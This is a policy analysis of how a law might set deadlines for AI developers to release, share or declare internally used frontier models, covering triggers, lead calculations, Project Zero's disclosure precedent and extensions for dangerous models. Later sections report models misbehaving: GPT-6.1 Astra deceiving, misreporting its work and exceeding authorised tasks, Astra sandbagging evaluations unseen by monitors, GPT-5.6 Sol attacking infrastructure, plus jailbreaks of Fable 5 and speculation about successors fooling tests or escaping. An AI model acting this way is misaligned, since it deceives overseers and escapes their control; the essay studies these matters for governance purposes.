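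A regulator could run a trial in which two similar groups do the same tasks, one with the internal model and the other with the public model. The result would depend heavily on the participants. Someone building websites might hardly notice the difference between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, while a biologist whose requests keep setting off the safeguards would notice it immediately. A company that replaces its model every 49 days might also have retired the one being tested before the results were ready.

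### A sample definition

A drafter can combine these tests by using a benchmark score to start the clock and a rough measure of usefulness to stop it. An illustrative clause for a release duty might read:

> A developer reaches a listed capability level on the first day that any of its internal systems, at any stage of development, scores at or above that level on the regulator's test. The regulator must test the system with the best harness and the fewest safeguards available to the developer's staff. Altering, renaming, replacing or retiring the system does not reset the deadline. The developer has released the capability when outsiders can use a system that scores no more than M points below that level on the same test, when tested with the harness, safeguards and usage limits that apply to outsiders.

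For a sharing duty, "outsiders" would mean the named recipients. A declaration duty would not need the last sentence, because the developer would comply by reporting that it had reached the level.

Suppose the level is 60% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Mythos 5.1 reaches it with 60.9%, while Fable 5.1 falls 4.2 points short at 55.8%. Anthropic would count as having released the capability if M were 5, but not if M were 3. Companies would therefore lobby hard over M, although it looks like a technical detail. In a case like Deep Think, the name of the underlying model would not matter under the clause, because only the score counts.

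Even if nobody deliberately underperformed on the test, the clause would still get some cases wrong, for example when a lucky score starts the clock too early. Suppose a company tests ten checkpoints that all have a true score of 57%, and each test has a standard error of two points. Each checkpoint has about a 7% chance of scoring 60% or more, so if the errors are independent, there is about a 50% chance that at least one will start the clock. If the regulator required a second test to confirm the result, the chance would fall to about 4%.

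Models at the same level can also differ greatly. If the levels are 50% and 70%, a company could internally use a model that scores 69% while the public has one that scores 50%, without triggering the time limit. Closer levels would reduce this problem, but they would require more testing, and the gaps between them would be closer in size to the measurement error.

The clause also doesn't account for cost. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 matches or beats Fable 5 on coding benchmarks at roughly half the cost per task. A company that kept such a model internal could do about twice as much work for the same money, even if both models scored the same. The regulator could give each model a fixed budget for the test, though it would then have to decide whether to measure spending by the developer's costs or by customer prices.

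The hardest case is a model especially good at its developer's own work, which thezvi suggests as a possible reason for not releasing Model 2. A model trained on a company's code and past experiments might score no higher than the public model on the regulator's test, yet speed up the company's research more than any other model it has. Outsiders might get little from using it, so releasing it would not necessarily remove the company's advantage.

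## Setting the start and the length of the deadline

The sample definition counts the deadline from a test score and leaves the number of days blank. A drafter could count from several other points, and the choice can move the due date by more than a month. The number of days determines how far ahead insiders can get before the duty applies.

### When the clock starts

| Trigger | What would prove it | How a company could postpone it |
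|---|---|---|
| End of training | Records of computing jobs | Keep training a little longer |
| First internal deployment | Access logs and messages to staff | Call the early use testing |
| Use by more than a set number of staff | A count of user accounts | Stop just below the number |
| Threshold score | A test that others can repeat | Put off the test |
| Fixed calendar date | The calendar | It can't, but it can deploy the model just after the date |

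A deadline that runs from the end of training is ambiguous because training has several stages. Pretraining stops on a particular day, which computing records would show. Refusal training and practice on coding or research tasks can continue for as long as the company likes, even while staff use the model. If the deadline runs from the end of pretraining, the period starts before the model is much use to anyone. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, so a 90-day limit would have expired about four months before the release, in the middle of the company's safety work. If the deadline runs from the end of all training, the period never starts for a company that updates its model every week.

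The deadline is best started at first internal deployment, because insiders' advantage begins when they start using the model for real work. But the company holds the logs that would show when this happened, and testing is hard to separate from real work. An engineer who asks a new checkpoint to fix a real bug is doing both. The law could presume that a use is real work if its output goes into the company's products, code or research.

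A minimum number of users would avoid arguments about engineers who briefly try out a checkpoint, but it would also exempt the case that worries people most, a small group running many copies of the model. If the minimum were 50, 49 users could include everyone who directs the company's research, and each could run hundreds of copies. Measuring the computing power used to run the model, as Kwon and Casper suggest, would avoid this problem.

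An outsider with access can check a threshold score, but someone has to run the test first. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its capacity is limited, so it may not measure a model until some time after release and may skip some models. If a law relied on METR's published scores, the deadline period could start late or never. Requiring a test every 30 days would limit the delay to 30 days.

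A fixed calendar date suits declarations, as in Greenblatt's quarterly schedule, because nobody can postpone it. It works badly for releases. Suppose companies had to release, on the first day of each quarter, every model they were using by then. A company that started using a model on 31 March would have to release it the next day, while one that waited until 2 April could keep it internal until 1 July.

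Mythos Preview shows how much the trigger matters. Under a 90-day limit that began at first internal deployment on 24 February, Anthropic's deadline would have been 25 May. If the limit began when training ended, the deadline would have been 6 July at the latest, because the final version existed by the announcement on 7 April. Fable 5 reached the public on 9 June. If that counts as releasing the capability, Anthropic would have missed the first deadline by 15 days but could have met the second with up to 27 days to spare.

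First internal deployment is probably the best main trigger for the deadline. A model's test score can still determine whether the rule covers it. To keep companies from gaining time by delaying the test, the law can count the days of internal use before it. If a model reaches the listed level in a test on day 40, those 40 days count unless the company shows that the model was weaker earlier.

### How far ahead a delay leaves insiders

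Suppose that a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, doubles every T days, and that the public gets each model D days after insiders. If insiders' horizon on day t is H × 2^(t/T), the public's is H × 2^((t−D)/T). Dividing the first by the second gives insiders' lead:

lead = 2^(D/T)

The starting horizon H cancels out, so only the delay and the pace of progress matter. To find the longest delay that keeps the lead below a chosen cap, a drafter can turn the formula round:

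D = T × log₂(cap)

The doubling times below come from METR (2026), except for the 122-day figure, which assumes a doubling every four months.

| Doubling time T | Basis | Lead after 30 days | Lead after 90 days | Lead after 180 days | Longest delay for a lead of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models since 2024 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 52 days |
| 122 days | Assumption | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 71 days |
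| 131 days | Models since 2023 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 77 days |
| 196 days | Models since 2019 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 115 days |

A lead of 2.0 means that if the best public model can handle ten-hour tasks, insiders have one that can handle twenty-hour tasks. It doesn't necessarily mean that insiders get twice as much work done.

These figures are illustrations and are not firm enough to put in a statute. The doubling time depends partly on which tasks METR uses. METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 109 days with its older set of tasks and 89 days with the newer set. For a lead of 1.5, those doubling times would allow deadlines of 64 and 52 days. A law based on this formula would have cut the deadline by 12 days mainly because METR had changed its test. Even with the newer tasks, the 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which allows any deadline between 63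 and 94 days.

The longest tasks matter most for measuring the newest models, and METR has few of them. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling every 89 days, going from the bottom of that range to the top takes about eleven months, so a regulator couldn't use such a measurement to tell whether a company was 52 days ahead.

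Other measures also leave the pace uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, but it could not give a precise growth rate because several curves fitted the data well. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, he says, the time horizon for OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. If he is right, T is longer for the work that matters here, and a given delay gives insiders a smaller lead.

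The formula also assumes smooth progress. On Anthropic's published chart, Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher than Opus 4.6 on the company's capability index, a gain that had previously taken around six months. Opus 4.6 had been on sale for only 19 days when staff got an early version of Mythos Preview. That version may have scored lower than the final one, but staff probably got much of the lead on the first day, which even a short deadline would not have prevented.

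### Why a fixed delay costs more as progress speeds up

If T halves, the lead from a given delay is squared. A 90-day delay that gives insiders a lead of 2 at one pace gives them a lead of 4 at double that pace.

A table by the access-parity proposal's author shows how this might play out, based on the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. It estimates uplift, or how many times faster software research goes with AI than without it. The question marks are in the original. The last two columns, calculated from the original figures, divide insiders' uplift by outsiders'.

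| Date | Best internal model | Insiders' uplift | Outsiders' uplift, 3-month lag | Outsiders' uplift, 6-month lag | Insiders' advantage, 3-month lag | Insiders' advantage, 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | Automated Coder | 2.8 | 2? | 1.5? | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| February 2029 | TED-AI | 84 | 9 | 3.3 | 9 | 25 |
| May 2029 | ASI | 1,700 | 84 | 9 | 20 | 189 |

An Automated Coder can do all of an AI company's coding. TED-AI at least matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, and ASI is far better than any human. A three-month lag behind insiders would be a modest handicap for outsiders in June 2028, but in May 2029 it would leave them with a twentieth of insiders' uplift.

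On these numbers, keeping insiders' advantage below 1.5 would require a deadline of about 108 days in June 2028. By the spring of 2029, the deadline would have to be about 12 days, assuming steady exponential growth between February and May. No company could build and test safeguards for a new kind of model in 12 days unless its AI did most of that work too.

The table is a forecast, and its last rows describe a world very different from today's. The author thinks the table probably overestimates the gap, because outsiders will concentrate on work that AI speeds up less than it speeds up software research.

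The acceleration METR has found so far is much smaller. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data and unreleased models' results. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR very tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If the central estimate is right, keeping a model internal for 90 days now gives insiders as much of a lead as 180 days did before.

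### The time developers need

A deadline short enough to keep the lead small may be too short for the work required before a release. The EU code's 20 business days (28 calendar days) for outside testing and the 30-day US government review would take 58 days in sequence, more than the 52 days that a lead of 1.5 allows at METR's fastest pace. If they ran at the same time, the developer would have 22 days left to fix any problems the testers found.

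Safeguards could take longer. It isn't clear how many of the 105 days before Fable 5's release went into its classifiers, but a 52-day deadline would have cut the total by about half. A rushed classifier may let attackers through, or it may block so many legitimate requests that the release does outsiders little good. Greenblatt's worry about hurried paperwork applies more strongly to a release deadline, because a bad safeguard can let someone use the model to break into a hospital's computers, which is worse than misleading a report's readers.

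Serving capacity is mainly a problem for public release, since a few dozen evaluators can probably share the computers that staff already use. A drafter could therefore set different deadlines for the three duties, such as 14 days to declare a capability, 30 days to share the model with evaluators and 90 days to release it. These numbers are also illustrations. The short deadlines would apply to the duties that need little preparation, and the public would know about the model before its release.

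### What Google's 90-day rule achieved

Software companies have faced disclosure deadlines for over a decade, though there is no comparable deadline for AI models. Project Zero, a team at Google, looks for security vulnerabilities in widely used software, including Google's own. It reports each vulnerability privately to the vendor (the company or project responsible for the software) and has traditionally given the vendor 90 days to provide a fix. If the vendor missed the deadline, Project Zero published the technical details anyway. From 2015, a vendor could get a 14-day grace period if it committed to shipping the fix within that time.

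For more than a decade before setting the deadline, the researchers had let vendors choose when to disclose. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero's policy page (2019). The deadline seems to have worked much better. Of the 1,927 vulnerabilities recorded on that page from February 2015 to July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 (85%) within 90 days and 238 (12%) in the grace period. Project Zero published the remaining 60 (3%) without a patch available.

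Vendors also got faster, taking an average of 67 days to fix vulnerabilities reported in 2019, 54 days in 2020 and 52 days in 2021 (Schoen, 2022). In 2021, only one fix missed both the deadline and the grace period. Schoen cautions that the samples are small and that the researchers' choice of targets could explain part of the change. Vendors may also handle Project Zero's reports faster than other people's because they know publication is coming. That would mean the deadline works, but perhaps by delaying fixes for bugs that other people report.

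Vendors varied widely around these averages. Linux took an average of 25 days to fix a bug, while Microsoft took 83 and needed the grace period for 15 of its 80 fixes, probably because it ships most security updates once a month. For three open-source browsers, developers made a patch public after an average of 9 days, then took another 37 to deliver it to users. Most of the delay came from distribution, which a vendor can speed up without rushing the repair. A similar breakdown of the time a frontier model stays internal would help someone drafting a deadline more than any of the estimates above, because it would separate necessary safety work from waiting.

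Willis (2020) wrote that vendors too often patched the reported bug without fixing its underlying cause, and worried that Project Zero's emphasis on fast patches might make this worse. For a year, Project Zero tried publishing every bug on day 90, even if the vendor had fixed it on day 20, so that vendors who patched sooner gave their users more time to install the patch. Willis (2021) reported no significant change in how quickly vendors developed patches. The team then switched to its *90+30 policy*, which gives the example of a bug fixed on day 47 and published 30 days later, on day 77.

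In 2021, Willis also expected to shorten the periods to 84 and 28 days the following year, but the 90+30 rule lasted until November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), Project Zero has dropped the grace period and will cut the deadline to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. It no longer has to decide whether a bug counts as fixed before publishing. Its researchers now find several vulnerabilities a week in software where they once found a few a year, so negotiating over each one was becoming unmanageable.

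Project Zero and Anthropic both attribute their shorter deadlines to AI, which now lets attackers find the same bugs much sooner. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that, from January 2027, Anthropic will give vendors 30 days for serious flaws that its models find and 45 days for others, down from 90. In contrast, OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves timelines open-ended by default, partly because complex bugs may take longer to fix.

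The vendors Project Zero consulted reasonably objected that a sudden cut could expose unfixed bugs to attackers, push vendors to fix the bugs Project Zero reported before more severe ones, and lead those who couldn't meet the deadline to stop trying. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins similarly warned in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that overworked maintainers would eventually burn out and give up. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys called the vendors' response fair, but said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* that the alternative was to let attackers set the deadline.

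A time limit on frontier models would lack two of the things that made Project Zero's deadline work. Project Zero has the vulnerability details and can publish them on the due date whatever the vendor does, while a regulator doesn't have the model and can only penalise a company that refuses to release it. Project Zero also knows when the period began, because it sent the report, but a regulator may not know that a model exists.

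Missing the deadline is also less dangerous for software than for frontier models. Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed bug usually helps attackers little, because they need several bugs and much more work to build a reliable attack. A frontier model released before its safeguards are ready could do much of that work for them. Project Zero's results come from roughly two thousand cases, so a few bad outcomes hardly affect the average. A limit on frontier models would apply to only a handful of releases a year, any one of which could go badly wrong.

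The reason for shortening the deadline for software bugs doesn't apply to internal models either. When attackers can rediscover a bug quickly, keeping it secret leaves users exposed. But the case for a short limit on internal models is strongest when rival companies can't catch up, because a developer's exclusive advantage ends sooner if they can quickly match its model.

Project Zero's policy of publicizing its deadlines would transfer well to AI models. In a trial described in Willis (2025), the team says publicly, within about a week of reporting a bug, which product it affects and when the deadline expires, but withholds the technical details until later. A developer could likewise announce, within a week of first deploying a new model internally, that the model exists and when it must be released. Outsiders could then tell if the developer missed the deadline.

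### Fixed, adjustable or a cap on the gap

With a fixed deadline, everyone knows the date in advance, and a company can plan its testing around it. But a fixed deadline protects less as AI progress speeds up. Project Zero's unfulfilled plan for 2022 suggests that a general intention to shorten the period later may not be carried out. Putting the reductions in the original rule, as Project Zero has now done, gives companies time to prepare and means legislators don't have to act again. The schedule could prove wrong, though, since nobody knows how fast AI will improve in 2028.

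An adjustable deadline would change with the measured pace. Suppose the law divided 90 days by the speedup since a base period. METR's central estimate for Anthropic, a speedup of 2, would give a deadline of 45 days, but its range of 1.3 to 3 would allow anything from 30 to 69 days. A company could fairly object to a court enforcing the middle of such a wide range.

Companies also control much of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's report, and METR said the redactions removed most of the evidence it considered most useful. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adding recent internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9. In this example, leaving them out would give the company 53 days instead of 47. A regulator using an adjustable deadline would need the full data, even if the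 public saw only the conclusion.

The measurement also took METR 78 days at Anthropic, longer than the 45-day deadline its estimate would imply, and its report covers only that company. Regulators would have to either repeat the measurement at every developer or apply one company's pace to them all.

A cap on the gap between what staff and the public can use, such as the ratio of 1.2 in the access-parity proposal, would directly limit the gap that the deadline is supposed to control. A company could comply by releasing a better model or by restricting its staff to a weaker one, and the rule would tighten automatically as progress accelerated. But the regulator would have to keep measuring what both groups can use, with errors that could easily exceed the permitted gap. And if a new model were far better than anything public, the company would break the rule as soon as staff started using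 it, so the law would still have to set a number of days for closing the gap.

The length could also vary by capability. For software bugs, Anthropic gives vendors less time to fix severe flaws, while Project Zero uses one period for nearly all flaws, reasoning that severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find them. A frontier model that is excellent at AI research should have a short deadline because it helps its developer pull ahead, but one that is excellent at hacking may need a long deadline because its safeguards take longer to build. Many models will be excellent at both, so these two main considerations will conflict. Setting one deadline for sharing with evaluators and a later one for public release seems easier to administer than setting a separate deadline for every skill.

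On the present evidence, a fixed deadline with scheduled reductions looks like the most practical choice, with the measured pace used only to bring a reduction forward. An illustrative clause might read:

> The release period is 90 days from a model's first internal deployment. Two years after this law takes effect, it falls to 60 days. If two consecutive independent assessments find that frontier capabilities are improving at least twice as fast as in the base period, the release period then in force halves, starting with the next model deployed internally.

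Requiring two assessments makes it less likely that one noisy result changes the law, but it also delays the response. If the regulator commissioned an assessment every six months and the pace of AI progress doubled just after one, the change would go undetected for nearly six months and unconfirmed for nearly a year. During that time, a company could still use each new model internally for 90 days, gaining a head start equal to 180 days of progress at the earlier pace, twice what the drafter intended.

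## Exceptions for models judged too dangerous to release

Any of these deadlines could run out while a model is still dangerous. Without exceptions, a release duty would then force the developer to release a system that could help people break into a power grid or make a biological weapon. This is the most serious objection to a release deadline, and recent models have made it more concrete. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" hacking ability, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In one test, Astra built an attack that ran commands on the host computer when a hardened browser opened an HTML file.

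Safeguards reduce the danger but don't remove it. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing safeguards. On OpenAI's own set of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts would be 83% (1 − 0.915^20). Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI's classifiers and account monitoring should catch many of the requests that the model itself doesn't refuse. If some still get through, the developer can switch off the model within hours, but people could still use any attacks it had already helped them write.

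### Why withholding a model may not be enough

*Beware delaying public deployment* makes the main reply, arguing that a company can use a withheld model to build a dangerous successor, and that probably no one could keep that successor off the market for good. The successor might fool the safety tests, outmanoeuvre the people trying to block its release, or escape, or thieves could steal its weights. The argument therefore supports delaying release only if development and internal deployment slow down too.

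This reply is about AI takeover and concentrated power, so someone worried about hackers could accept it and still want the delay. The author concedes that withholding the first models that pose a real risk of catastrophic misuse probably reduces the danger in the short term. The effect is less clear over roughly one to five years, because gradual release shows people what models can do and lets more defenders prepare. The author thinks delay is probably harmful in the long run, because the worst weapons may come from technologies that superintelligent AI has yet to invent, and a society that has adapted to AI gradually should cope with them better.

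On balance the author favours release, except for someone who cares only about misuse in the next few weeks or months. Unfortunately, a regulator deciding whether a particular model can go on sale is in that position, because officials will get no credit for better preparedness in 2031 if the model helps someone shut down a hospital next month.

A regulator could instead deliberately keep the public well behind, so that defenders always have better models than attackers. The author thinks this might be the best strategy against misuse in the near to medium term, though it would be expensive and require discipline. If that discipline failed, the public would get a large jump in capability at once, with less preparation than gradual release would have allowed.

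The author thinks biology probably favours attackers more than hacking does, but that refusing dangerous biology requests does less harm to defenders. A developer could perhaps sell a model that always refuses such requests, but people securing software need many of the same skills as people attacking it. An exception for hacking therefore has to specify which defenders get access while the model is withheld.

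In late June, the author judged the catastrophic risk from Mythos-level models to be quite low and tentatively thought Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. About six weeks later, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra. The argument for early release is less convincing for a model like Astra if its safeguards aren't ready.

Public release speeds up rivals' research, but this would be a bad ground for an exception, because it is true of every frontier model and every developer could therefore claim the exception. Shrinking the leader's lead is also much of the purpose of a time limit.

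### Three cases from 2026

The table applies the three duties to the models that companies or officials held back in 2026. It shows what each duty would have required, but not whether the developer would have met the deadline, because the dates of first internal deployment aren't established.

| Case | Release duty | Sharing duty | Declaration duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic complied for most work on 9 June, then export controls made compliance illegal | Access for American evaluators only, while the controls lasted | Nothing more for these two, but a report on any better internal model |
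| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI complied for most work on 3 September, but would need an extension for advanced hacking | Access for named evaluators, including to the hacking functions | OpenAI announced the possible capability on 7 August |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release of something equally capable, or an extension | Access for named evaluators despite the cancelled launch | A report of any listed capability the model had reached |

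The export controls came three days after Fable 5 went on sale. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access, and that the company shut off both models late on Friday 12 June. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter imposing the controls gave no specific details of the government's concern.

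Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself and was eager to resume selling Fable 5.

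On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupts harmless coding more often. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity. Reports that officials feared a China-linked group would get access are based on anonymous sources.

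A law with a release duty would have to suspend the deadline while a government order like this one prevents release. Sharing the models with outside testers would have been easier than releasing them, because a company can check the nationality of fifty named testers far more easily than that of every customer. The order would still have excluded foreign evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. The order did not forbid American employees to use either model, so it could have widened the gap between internal and public access for as long as it lasted.

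OpenAI handled Astra more gradually. It concluded on 6 August that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability, and disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). At the same time, it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began a broad release two days later. The advanced hacking functions would go first to a small group of testers, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

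The sample definition of a released capability tests the public model with the safeguards that outsiders face. Under this definition, OpenAI would have released Astra's coding ability on 3 September but not its full hacking ability, so it would have needed an extension only for hacking. Extensions should therefore apply to individual capabilities rather than whole models. Otherwise, one dangerous skill could keep a model's other capabilities internal too. Safeguards do not separate capabilities perfectly, though. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

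OpenAI's main stated concern with GPT-6.1 Astra was the model's own behaviour. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company cancelled the planned October launch after internal tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a similar account in The New York Times.

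A developer that cancels a model's launch can still use the model internally, or train the same base model further until it becomes the next product. If the danger is that criminals will misuse the model, it makes some sense to let employees use it while keeping it from the public, since the company can vet and watch its staff. But if the model deceives its users and exceeds its instructions, employees are exposed too, and they may be giving it access to the company's code and computers. OpenAI could reply that its staff have better monitoring than customers do and know what to look for. Still, an exception that lets a company keep using a deceptive model to build its successor would permit what the AI Futures author fears most.

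### Who should grant an extension, and on what evidence

A deadline has no force if the developer can grant its own extensions, so an outside body would have to approve them. The obvious choice in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but an administration could use its control of CAISI to give its allies more time than their rivals, or to let a company keep a model internal in return for giving the administration private use of it.

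Private reviewers have a different weakness, which is that a developer hiring its own auditor will look for one inclined to give it the extension it wants. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have had CAISI license independent organisations to audit developers, including on whether their precautions against catastrophe are adequate. Transformer reported that an aide to Representative Trahan expected the eventual bill to make companies follow the auditors' recommendations. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps sooner and more independently than a private auditing industry that barely exists yet.

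Any reviewer will also be tempted to approve extension requests. If an official refuses an extension and the model then helps someone commit mass murder, the public will blame the official, but hardly anyone will notice the harm from an extension that was wrongly granted. One remedy is to let CAISI grant a single short extension and require a body outside the President's control, such as a panel of judges with security clearance, to approve anything longer.

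A developer that wants to keep its model private gains by making it sound more dangerous, so the evidence would differ from that in an ordinary safety review. The developer should have to show that the model can do harm that public models can't and that outside testers have defeated its safeguards. It should also have to say when it expects to have better ones. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would not meet the first requirement.

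Anthropic has proposed four criteria for scoring jailbreaks that would help here: how far the jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily other people could find it. The scheme is a draft by companies with an interest in the result, but it would have given officials and Anthropic specific criteria to argue about in June. The developer should not do the scoring itself. Claims that a model is deceptive or exceeds its instructions would need separate tests.

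A renewable 30-day extension looks reasonable for problems like those of 2026. The export controls lasted 18 days, and OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning. Fable 5 would have missed a 90-day limit, counted from staff's first access to Mythos Preview, by 15 days, which one extension would have covered. But if internal use continued and capabilities doubled every 89 days, one extension would raise insiders' lead from a factor of 2.0 to 2.5, and three in a row would raise it to 4.1.

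A limit on the number of renewals would stop a company from withholding a model forever, but it could force the release of a model that is still dangerous. It seems safer to allow further renewals but make each one harder to get and restrict what the developer can do with the model in the meantime.

### What happens if the reviewer is late

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI has the staff and equipment to do it. CAISI could recommend precautions but not block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its own response. The law would set a deadline for CAISI, but the blueprint doesn't specify how many days. If CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

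The rule protects companies from a slow or hostile agency. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the rule constrains developers least when CAISI is overloaded, because "the consequence of the regulator being too busy is that the model ships." The Institute suggests a time-limited extension instead, or funding that matches the number of evaluations. Anthropic's rival framework would let the government block or reverse a release.

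If five developers each produced a new frontier model every 49 days (the median gap reported for early 2026), CAISI would receive a model to evaluate about every ten days. At 28 calendar days per evaluation, it would need about three full teams working at the same time. The institute expects skilled people, whom companies pay far better, to be scarcer than computing power.

Under the rule in OpenAI's blueprint, a developer whose evaluation is late may release its model or wait. If a release deadline were added, the developer would have to release the model even if its own tests had found a serious danger. A late evaluation must therefore not count as a finding that the model is safe.

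The law needs a rule for extension requests that the agency doesn't answer in time. Treating unanswered requests as refused could force the release of a dangerous model because the agency is understaffed, while treating them as approved would let developers keep models internal by sending more requests than the agency can handle. A single automatic extension of 14 days, on the same conditions as a granted one, would limit both problems. If the reviewer still hadn't decided by the end of it, the developer or an accredited evaluator could ask a court to order a decision, and the model would be withheld until then. The court would have to act within days, because a government could use the delay to hold back a company it dislikes.

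### Conditions while the model stays internal

An extension could come with any of three conditions, which a drafter can combine.

| Condition | What outsiders gain | What insiders keep | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The declaration still falls due | Knowledge that the capability exists | Exclusive use of the model | May alert attackers and rivals |
| Named evaluators still get access | An independent check on the claimed danger | Use of the model in research and products | More people who could leak or misuse it |
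| Internal use stops or narrows | Time for public models to catch up | Very little, if use really stops | Less safety research, and a reason to hide danger |

There is little reason to excuse a developer from declaring a dangerous capability. For example, OpenAI announced its concern about Astra before tests of the model were complete, without telling attackers how to use it. If even a model's existence were sensitive, the developer could report the capability to the regulator alone.

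Giving evaluators access is more dangerous but also more useful, because the reviewer can't judge the developer's claim without it. Outsiders could also look for misbehaviour that staff missed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without the monitors noticing. A model like that needs more scrutiny than a company's own staff can give it. The evaluators could work on the developer's premises, which would make the model harder to steal.

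### Whether internal use should stop too

The third condition follows most directly from the AI Futures argument, and it also makes a claim of danger more believable. Suppose, for illustration, that exclusive internal use of a model is worth $5 million a day to its developer and sales would bring in $3 million a day. If an extension allows internal use, the developer gains $2 million a day by exaggerating the danger. If internal use has to stop, the developer loses both the sales and the research advantage, so it has a reason to request an extension only when the danger is real and to fix the safeguards quickly.

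A model can endanger a company's employees even if it is never released to customers. In tests modelled on the attack on Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding infrastructure in 56% of runs when OpenAI removed its production safeguards. Astra never did so.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches a Critical threshold, "irrespective of deployment plans." *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stricter controls that OpenAI applied in the summer of 2026. The company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. Each kind of work resumed once it met new security requirements. OpenAI's largest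 planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI's experience shows that a company can restrict internal use and stay in business, though OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research." Monitoring alone takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. The precedent is limited because OpenAI chose the restrictions itself, and did so to stop its models from escaping control. A legal condition would have to restrict what the model is used for, since even a perfectly isolated model can design its successor.

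The strongest argument against the third condition is that it could stop the work that makes a model safe. OpenAI found through testing that GPT-6.1 Astra was deceptive, and Anthropic had to run Fable 5 to train a better classifier for it. The best model may also be the best assistant for safety research in general. The AI Futures piece accepts that internal use can help a company assess whether a model has the intended goals, but would prefer that use to start in settings with lower stakes than AI research.

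The condition could also make developers less honest. If admitting a danger means losing the use of its best model, a company may avoid tests that would reveal the danger, or release the model with weak safeguards instead of asking for more time. A company that reports a problem would fall behind competitors that keep quiet and foreign developers that the law doesn't cover. If the model could find flaws in the company's own systems, a complete ban on using it would also leave those flaws for a thief to discover.

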